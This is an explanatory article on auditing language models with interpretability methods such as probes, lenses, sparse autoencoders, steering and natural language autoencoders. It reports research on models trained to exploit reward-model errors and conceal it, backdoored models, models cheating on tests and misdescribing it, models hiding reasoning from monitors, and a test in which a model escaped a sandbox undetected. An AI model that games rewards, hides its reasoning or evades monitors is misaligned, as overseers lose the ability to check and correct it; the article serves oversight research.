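# Auditing AI alignment with interpretability, and the risks of disclosing what audits find

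## What an alignment audit is and why auditors look inside the model

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether an AI model has objectives or behaviours that its developers did not intend, including ones that questioning the model does not reveal. Most of the models audited are large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents. Their behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of text and then on ratings of their answers, so auditors cannot check it by reading the source code. Instead, they question the model, test it in situations that might bring out unintended behaviour, search its training data and, where they have access, examine the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers call the study of those numbers interpretability.

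### From text to activations

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It looks up a list of numbers for every token and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a feed-forward step then transforms the list further, and the model adds both results to what was already there:

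new list = old list + attention output + feed-forward output

The list for one token at one layer is an activation. In the text "The capital of France is", the activation at the last token encodes little beyond the word "is" in the early layers. Attention then adds information from "France" and "capital", and some layers later the activation encodes something close to "Paris", before the model has written anything. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

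Weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does to the activations, the lists of numbers passing through it. Training sets the weights, and in ordinary use they stay the same between conversations, while the activations are new for every text. A model with 60 layers and 5,000 numbers per activation produces 300 million of these numbers when it reads a thousand tokens. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the raw lists as opaque to a human reader. Most of interpretability consists of methods for making activations understandable, such as sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of recognisable concepts.

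Access to a model's activations depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines, record every activation and change the weights. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and outsiders send text in and get text back.

Auditors call a method black-box if it uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and white-box if it involves reading or changing the model's internals. Reading a model's written reasoning counts as black-box because that reasoning is also output. White-box work on a closed model needs the developer's permission.

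### The same answer for different reasons

A capability test measures what a model can do by counting its successes on tasks with checkable results, such as solving a maths problem or repairing a program. An alignment audit examines what the model tends to do with its abilities, and why. A model can cheat on a capability test, for example by hard-coding answers to a programming task, which raises its score without showing the skill the test is supposed to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reads through transcripts by hand to keep such cases out of its published capability results. AISI uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. An alignment auditor would also want to know what caused the cheating.

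Asking the model does not settle that. The Decoder reported that when AISI questioned models that had cheated on cybersecurity tests, the models described their conduct as wrong in fewer than half of cases and often presented the forbidden action as permitted.

Good behaviour is even harder to interpret. Suppose two models receive a request for a brownie recipe and give the same sensible one, which contains chocolate. One includes chocolate because the user wants brownies, and the other because it picked up the belief in training that graders give high marks to any recipe containing chocolate. An auditor couldn't tell the models apart from these recipes alone. Asking for an omelette recipe would reveal the difference, because only the second model would add chocolate, but the auditor would have to think of that test among an enormous number of possible ones.

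The chocolate example comes from a real experiment. Developers commonly train chatbots against a reward model, a second AI that scores answers by imitating human ratings, and reward models make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a version of Claude, the company's language model, that its researchers deliberately trained to exploit such mistakes. They worried that companies would release models that are "right for the wrong reasons", whose answers satisfy the test but whose motives nobody has examined. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing tests. Either a well-aligned model or one that recognised the tests and behaved well only during them would get that score.

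### The steps of a white-box audit

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the technical core of the work as breaking a network into parts, forming hypotheses about what the parts do, and validating those hypotheses. An audit adds a question before these steps and a report after them. Using the chocolate model as an example, an audit runs as follows.

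1. The auditors start from a question, usually about something odd. Why does this model put chocolate in an omelette? Asking it directly gets them little. When the same model slipped chocolate into a sushi recipe, its explanation was that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

2. They collect evidence from the internals. While the model writes the recipe, they list the concepts active in its activations. Anthropic found the expected ones about cooking and, among them, some about the errors of reward models. Searching the training data with the recipe as the query turned up only more recipes, so here the activations gave a lead that a text search did not.

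3. They form a hypothesis: the model adds chocolate because it has learned that reward models favour it. A useful hypothesis also rules something out. If the cause were merely a batch of strange recipes in the training data, the oddity should stay in the kitchen. If the cause is a general pursuit of high scores, other tasks should show other oddities.

4. They run a causal test. A concept can be active in a model without affecting the output, much as a person can think of chocolate and cook a plain omelette. So the auditors intervene. Anthropic's researchers switched the reward-model concepts off and on and established that these were causing the chocolate.

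5. They look for confirmation in the model's ordinary behaviour, with nothing altered. Interventions can push a model into states it would never reach by itself, and a result that appears only under intervention is weak evidence about normal use. The chocolate model passed this check: it also exploited reward-model errors that it had never practised exploiting. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a new method of reading activations in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they likewise checked what it suggested by independent means, including other interpretability techniques and varied prompts.

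6. They write a report that names the cause, the evidence for it and the other behaviours that the same cause should produce. In Anthropic's exercise, the people who had trained the model graded the reports, because they knew the answer.

Real audits lack that last luxury. If auditors examine a newly trained model and find nothing, the model may be fine or the audit may be poor, and the report reads the same either way. Researchers therefore practise on model organisms, models that they have deliberately trained to have a known fault. (The name comes from biology, where laboratories study fruit flies and mice in place of harder subjects.)

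Anthropic built the chocolate model in stages. Its researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, used generated documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that these errors were real, and trained it to exploit all but five of them. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that the model had been told reward models liked them. When it began exploiting errors it hadn't been trained to exploit, the researchers could therefore be confident that it was seeking high scores. By default the model freely admitted this, and they had to train it further to keep quiet. In January 2026, Anthropic tried its pre-release audit methods on more hostile models, which had been trained to sabotage the company openly.

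A planted fault is an imperfect substitute for an accidental one. The documents about reward-model errors were a small, findable part of the chocolate model's training data, and Anthropic warned that auditors cannot expect a real fault to have such a clear source. It also sensibly declined to conclude from a single experiment that interpretability adds value to audits in practice.

### Written reasoning reveals less than it did

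Until recently, there was a good argument that auditors didn't need to look inside a model, because they could read what it writes while it thinks. Many current models produce a chain of thought, which is working written in ordinary language, before they answer. The architecture gives some reason to expect this working to be informative. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to process each token, so a calculation with more successive steps than the layers can hold has to pass through the written text, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) recommended investing in this kind of monitoring alongside other safety methods, but cautioned that the opportunity might be fragile.

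Monitorability has turned out to be fragile. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as how well observers can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. On December 2, 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties monitorability depends on were weakening. The accompanying technical paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

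The clearest evidence comes from problems that models solve without writing down any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems this way that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was an estimated 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from a separate group, puts Astra's figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes on the group's own, broader set of tasks. That estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all of them. The same group's earlier median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

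These results show that models can now do a good deal of reasoning without leaving a trace in the text, although silent arithmetic is far from a concealed plan. AISI also measured how well models control the text that does appear. Recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

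Monitoring actions alone does not make up for the loss. In another AISI test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can touch, while a monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reported. The model refused in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

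OpenAI has reported the same trend in its own models. According to The Stack, OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation for Astra a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought could be monitored. Tomek Korbak, then on OpenAI's technical staff, wrote that this monitoring was central to the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now". According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did and that the company did not intend this.

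The lack of intent is not very reassuring, because the cause seems to be ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes reasoning without written steps to better text prediction in the first phase of training and to some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning, the later phase in which a model learns from scores, can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows, and so can training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call both measures, reasoning without written steps and control over written reasoning, imperfect proxies for monitorability. They still expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

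*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability researchers have turned from the long-term goal of fully understanding neural networks towards work that could help safety within 18 months. It gives two reasons, which make up much of the case for white-box auditing as it stood at the end of 2026. First, models now do more of their thinking without putting it into words, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems this way. Second, AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigating such incidents often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

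An interpretability team is likely to consider interpretability urgent, but the evidence here comes independently from AISI and OpenAI. It supports the need for better oversight more strongly than it shows that interpretability can meet that need. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, concluded that existing oversight methods largely worked on current systems, but that their foundations were likely to erode and newer methods were not yet mature enough to compensate. It listed human-interpretable internal representations among the properties that might not last. The experts disagreed about whether future models will do all their reasoning in internal states. If they do, auditors will have to look for that reasoning mainly in the models' activations.

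### Dual use

Much of what an audit produces is dual-use, meaning that it serves both protective and harmful purposes. Knowing which part of a model's internals a safeguard depends on helps a developer strengthen the safeguard, but it also helps someone else who holds the weights to weaken it. Auditors and developers therefore have to decide how much to publish, who else may see the rest, and which tools to release. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot make all its safety information public, partly because some of it could help malicious actors and partly because some is commercially sensitive, so it gives selected outside evaluators deep access and has them share their evidence and conclusions.

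## Finding and altering concepts in a model's activations

An activation consists of thousands of numbers, and auditors need ways to identify the concepts they represent, such as "chocolate" or "French". Auditors can read concepts from activations with linear probes, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which return numbers or single words. The newer natural language autoencoders and activation oracles return whole sentences. Auditors can also steer a model, which means changing its activations to see how its behavior changes.

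To keep the arithmetic small, imagine a model whose activations have only three numbers. At one token of a cake recipe, the activation is

h = (3.0, 1.6, 1.3)

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier for one property, which the auditor chooses in advance. Suppose the property is "this text is about food". The auditor runs the model on some texts about food and some about other things, records an activation for each at one layer, and labels it. Training then finds a weight for each number in the activation, plus a constant, so that the weighted sum separates the two groups:

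ŷ = g(W·h + b)

W holds the weights, b is the constant, and g turns the sum into a probability. With W = (0.5, 1, 0) and b = −2, the sum for the recipe token is 1.5 + 1.6 − 2 = 1.1, which g converts to a 0.75 probability that the text is about food.

If the probe does well on new texts, the activations contain information about food, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains why a probe can succeed even when the model does not use the information. The information may be left over from an earlier layer's computation, with no later layer using it. Or the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a supposed noun detector may really detect rare words. A complicated enough probe can even find patterns in noise.

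To check for that last problem, researchers train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real ones. A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has shown very little. To find out whether the model uses the information, they have to intervene. In amnesic probing, they remove the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction, w:

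h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

If the model then gets worse at recipes, it was probably using the removed information. If nothing changes, the model may have a second copy elsewhere. Researchers can also take the food component from a recipe's activation, insert it while the model reads a text about cars, and see whether the output shifts towards food.

A detector can be useful even if what it measures only correlates with bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model that behaved normally until a trigger appeared in its input and then followed a hidden policy. The researchers asked whether the model was doing something dangerous, supplied the answers "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the average activations as a detector. They built it without examples of the trigger or the hidden behaviour, yet it ranked a triggered input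 above an untriggered one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the activations for the two kinds of input were so far apart that many directions would have separated them. A subtler fault might be harder to detect.

A probe's main practical weakness is that it covers only concepts somebody thought to label, so an auditor who doesn't suspect that chocolate matters won't train a probe for it.

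### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no labels, because it borrows the model's own last step. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its final activation by a fixed table called the unembedding matrix, W_U, which has a row for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does this early, with the activation from an intermediate layer ℓ:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Ranking the tokens by probability gives roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. For the prompt "The capital of France is", "Paris" should rank first by the last layer.

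This works only if the intermediate layers encode information the same way as the last layer, and often they don't. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the readings are unreliable in early layers and that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A refinement called the tuned lens trains a correction for each layer so that the reading matches the model's final output. As a result, it tends to show the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, which are usually what an auditor wants to see.

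Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, took a different approach with the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to an activation at layer ℓ shifts the final activations at the same token and later ones. Averaging this over a thousand prompts gave them a matrix, J_ℓ, to apply before the last step:

p = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

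The logit lens is the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J_ℓ leaves the activation unchanged. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the Jacobian lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The readings are still noisy in about the first third of the model, and in the last few layers they just give the model's prediction for the next word. The lens also reads one token at a time. If a model splits "photoperiodism" into several tokens, an auditor may see only "photo" in the list and be unable to tell whether the concept has to do with plants or cameras. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their early tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's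 reasoning more reliably. But because J_ℓ is an average over many texts, a word in the list doesn't establish what the concept did in the text at hand.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that nobody has named in advance. Researchers developed SAEs for language models because looking for concepts in individual neurons had worked poorly. Neurons are small units that each compute one number, and a model's feed-forward steps contain thousands of them. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons do not stand for a single concept, and gave the example of one in an image model that responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction spread across many neurons.

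An SAE tries to recover these directions. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation into a list of strengths, z, most of them zero. Its second half multiplies each strength by that feature's direction, d, and adds up the results:

ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

The directions together make up the dictionary. For a model's middle layers, it typically has four to eight times as many features as the activation has numbers. Training adjusts both halves to minimise this loss, averaged over the activations from a large collection of text:

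L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalising the number of active features would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for training.

Suppose the toy model's dictionary has two features, "chocolate" with d₁ = (1, 0, 0) and "baking" with d₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). For the recipe token, the encoder gives them strengths of 3 and 2. The reconstruction is

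ĥ = 3·(1, 0, 0) + 2·(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 1.2, 1.6)

The real activation was (3.0, 1.6, 1.3), so the difference is (0, 0.4, −0.3) and the squared error is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 and the loss is 0.75. Lowering the strengths to 2.95 and 1.95 raises the error to 0.255 but cuts the penalty to 0.49, so the loss falls to 0.745. Training with this loss therefore tends to make the strengths a little too low. Some newer designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k strongest features, where k is commonly between 32 and 150.

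The unexplained remainder, (0, 0.4, −0.3), may be noise, or it may contain a concept that the dictionary lacks, which could be the one the auditor is looking for.

The SAE produces numbered directions, without names like "chocolate". To label a feature, researchers collect the texts on which it is strongest and work out what they have in common, usually with an automated pipeline. The label is a guess, and the feature may not fully match it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words that start with S that may not respond to "short", because a separate feature in the dictionary responds to that word instead. Anyone using the first feature to detect words that start with S would miss those cases without knowing it.

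Which concepts an SAE has features for depends heavily on the text used to train it. Training favours features that reduce the average error, so a concept that rarely appears in the text is unlikely to get one. An SAE trained on encyclopaedia articles might have excellent features for rivers but none for a chatbot's habit of apologising. *Understanding and steering Llama 3*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports trying several combinations of datasets for an SAE on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. A dataset of chatbot conversations gave the most effective features for chat. This dependence on training text is awkward for auditors, who are often looking for something rare. The model may represent a concept even if the SAE has no feature for it.

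Barez and colleagues report that when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features stay the same, although frequent and clear features tend to reappear. They recommend treating the features as one valid approximate breakdown of the activations, and considering a probe when the auditor already knows which concept to look for.

### Steering

Steering adds a vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs:

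h′ = h + a·v

The vector v is a direction for some concept, and a sets how strongly to apply it. Adding the toy model's "baking" feature with a = 2 gives

h′ = (3.0, 1.6, 1.3) + 2·(0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3.0, 2.8, 2.9)

The strength of "baking" rises from 2 to 4, and "chocolate" stays at 3 because the two directions are at right angles. A real dictionary has more features than the activation has numbers, so their directions can't all be at right angles, and adding one to the activation generally changes the measured strengths of others.

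Researchers can take v from an SAE, but more often they compute it from contrasting prompts. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did this for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, one of which was talking like a pirate. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that called for it and five that called for the opposite or for something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They recorded the activations at layer 15 and subtracted one average from the other:

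v = average h with the behaviour − average h without it

Whatever the two sets of prompts share, such as the topics of the questions, cancels out. All differences between them remain in v, including unintended ones. If the pirate prompts are also more cheerful, v will include some cheerfulness too.

In Bas and Novak's tests, a behaviour became more pronounced as steering strength increased, peaked at low to moderate strengths, and then declined, while the coherence of the answers fell throughout. Coherence, scored out of 100 by another model, averaged 49 under steering and about 88 when the researchers instead told the tested model how to behave. Steering worked well for personality traits such as extraversion, averaging 90.8, slightly above the 87.9 for instructions. For public figures such as Marie Curie, it averaged only 51.4, against 89.1 for instructions. Bas and Novak concluded that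 steering can amplify a disposition but is poor at supplying knowledge. The distance between the two sets of activations did not predict which vectors would work (the correlation was −0.045), so researchers have to try a vector to find out.

If adding the "baking" direction makes a model bring up cakes, the direction can cause talk of cakes in that setting, which a probe cannot establish. But this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction without steering, especially if a large multiple of it was added. It also doesn't prove that the label is right, since a direction for "dessert" or "birthday" could have the same effect. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend also removing the feature, to see whether the behaviour stops, and checking that the side effects fit the label. Steering can have unintended effects, including on a model's refusals.

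### Comparing a model before and after training

A large model has far too many features for an auditor to examine them all. But many faults arise in the later stages of training, and developers usually have a copy of the model from before those stages. Model diffing compares the internals of the two models to find what the later training introduced or strengthened. An auditor of the chocolate-adding model could compare it with the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku it came from and start with the features that had strengthened the most.

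The simplest way to find concepts that training changed is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the earlier model, run both models on the same prompts, and compare how strongly each SAE feature activates. This can miss a concept that is new to the later model, because the SAE may have no feature for it. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning one set of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. A feature whose direction has a large norm in the later model and a norm near zero in the earlier one is a candidate for something the training added.

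A feature that appears exclusive to one model is only a candidate difference, because the method produces false positives. Barez and colleagues report that crosscoders trained with the usual sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Training can also rotate a concept's direction without changing the concept, and current dictionary methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one.

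Comparing two models' answers can work as well as comparing their internals. Barez and colleagues describe work by Kempf and colleagues (2026), who had a language model summarise the differences between two models' responses to the same prompts. This method matched an SAE-based comparison on many measures, found more abstract differences in behaviour, and also works on closed models.

### The return to single neurons

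SAEs became popular because researchers believed that single neurons were mostly unreadable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, disputed this, arguing that the field, Cammarata included, had misread its early evidence. Preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B suggested that, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, about 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. Another 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

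Cammarata attributes much of the difference to better tools and modern models. Much of the apparent muddle, Cammarata says, comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then picked up "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think they were unrelated. The 90% figure is rough, Cammarata says, because it depends on what counts as one job and how weak a response to include.

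In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements from another Qwen model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

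In November, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons do instead of what activates them. Each neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its own number and adds the result to the activation. This is the same operation as steering, h + a·v, except that the text determines a. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens to interpret these fixed vectors. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated things, a program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

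Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had shown in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of SAEs. Separate groups have now produced good evidence that neurons are far more readable than most researchers believed in 2023. It is less certain how far this extends. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Within each family of standard models, larger ones needed a smaller share of their neurons, but the number needed for each token still rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. No auditor can read 286,000 descriptions per token, so software would have to do it. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that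 nobody outside the labs knows how well these techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

Neurons appeal to auditors because they are already part of the model. Auditors don't have to train a dictionary, whose contents would depend on the training text and the random initialization. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks in open-weight models. Neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, which is model diffing without an SAE, also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so probes remain useful for detection.

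The case for SAEs has weakened further, because an auditor no longer has to train one before looking for unexpected concepts. They may still be useful for the activations that pass between layers, where all the layers add their contributions to the same few thousand numbers. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition there but not in the neurons, mainly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. The argument rests on theory and small models. If it is right, superposition is a real problem and SAEs were a reasonable response to it, but researchers had located it in the wrong part of the network.

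## Translating activations into readable text

Researchers have also trained language models to describe activations in whole sentences. These descriptions are much easier to read than scores or numbered features but harder to check, because a language model can write a fluent description that is false.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which provides a partial check by translating each activation into English and back. Chalnev (2026), in *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, independently developed nearly the same method and judged that its outputs were often plausible but were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

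### From activation to text and back

An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short English explanation, and the reconstructor turns that explanation back into an activation. If the result is close to the original activation, the explanation must have carried much of its information.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target, the model under study, which stays unchanged. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with instructions to describe a vector. The researchers replace the list of numbers for one token in this prompt with the activation. The verbalizer then writes an explanation of four or five short passages, token by token. The reconstructor is cut off after the layer that produced the activation. It processes the explanation, and a learned transformation turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of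 the original activation.

Training tries to minimise the reconstruction loss:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, scaled to length 1. The size of this error depends partly on how varied the activations are, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The vector h̄ is the average of all the activations, so the denominator is the error of a reconstructor that returns this average regardless of the explanation. That reconstructor would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

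Suppose there are only two activations, (0.8, 0.6, 0) from a recipe and (0, 0.6, 0.8) from a text about cars. Their average is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the recipe and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for the cars, each squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and

FVE = 1 − 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.75

Training has two stages. The first is a supervised warm start, needed because a fresh copy of the target has not been trained to read an activation in place of a token and writes nonsense about it. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model might be thinking about at each cut. In practice, these descriptions are summaries of the passage. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce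 the activation from the summary. This typically brings the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

In the second stage, the two models train together on new activations, without summaries. The reconstructor learns by regression. Its error changes smoothly with its weights, so the training program can calculate how to adjust them. This calculation doesn't work for the verbalizer, which has to choose between separate words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead. For the open-weight models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, the reconstructor estimates the activation from each one, and training makes the explanations that led to the closest estimates more likely. By the end of training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

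The loss does not require an explanation to be true or even legible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the warm start to teach the verbalizer to write sensible English, and on a penalty to stop it drifting from that style. In some early runs without a warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work at Anthropic had found that a smaller Claude model considers "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before writing the second. The NLA's explanation of Opus 4.6's activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this was related to the rhyme.

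They rewrote the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the difference between them gave a steering vector:

Δ = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The researchers added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation only at the line break. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

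The experiment is good evidence that the rabbit in the explanation corresponds to something that influences the rhyme, but not that the whole explanation was accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, notes that the NLA attributed phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" to the prompt, which did not contain them. Adding a "mouse" vector might also make a model write about mice even if it had planned nothing.

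A second experiment partly addresses that last worry. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked it for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the explanations to say that even numbers were penalized, and steered the model with the difference. It gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. Because the edit changed the reward but not the answer, the researchers took this as evidence that the explanation captured a belief the model held before it chose a number.

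Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The activation would then influence the choice, but it could represent the instructions or a leaning towards some output instead of a belief. This reading seems safer, especially since the result depended on small details of the set-up and apparently did not replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

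### Private codes

Two models trained together might develop a private code that misleads anyone else who reads it. For example, the verbalizer could write about cats whenever an activation concerned cars, and the reconstructor would learn to translate this back.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes in the explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French, which all preserve meaning. If the information had been in the exact wording or order, the FVE should have fallen sharply, but it fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow over training. Cutting the explanations to two or three sentences, or removing their contradictions, did lower the FVE substantially, but those changes also remove content.

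These tests would miss the cats-for-cars code, because it survives translation into French. A better test uses a second reconstructor that never trained with the verbalizer. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) did this with small NLAs trained on artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstruction depended on some false wording. With the independent reconstructor, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

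The evidence from NLAs for real language models is less alarming. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) made a similar swap with two NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models, and found signs of a private convention in the one for Gemma 3 12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5 7B. Private conventions are therefore a real possibility, but they don't seem to be the main reason to distrust current explanations.

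### Reliable themes and invented details

The main reason is confabulation, the confident invention of details. Given a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, the NLA for Opus 4.6 correctly identified the subject but named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims were common and their rate stayed roughly flat over training. Figures quoted in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) put this NLA's accuracy at 64% for claims about themes, 28% for claims about particular people or things, and 24% for claims about details.

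Independent tests of smaller models have found worse results. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models. The source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one explanation gave three different names, all wrong. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three models, false claims became more frequent as reconstruction improved.

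Even so, an AI judge that saw only one of these explanations could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates 97–99% of the time. An explanation can evidently convey a passage's topic and likely continuation while getting most of the details wrong.

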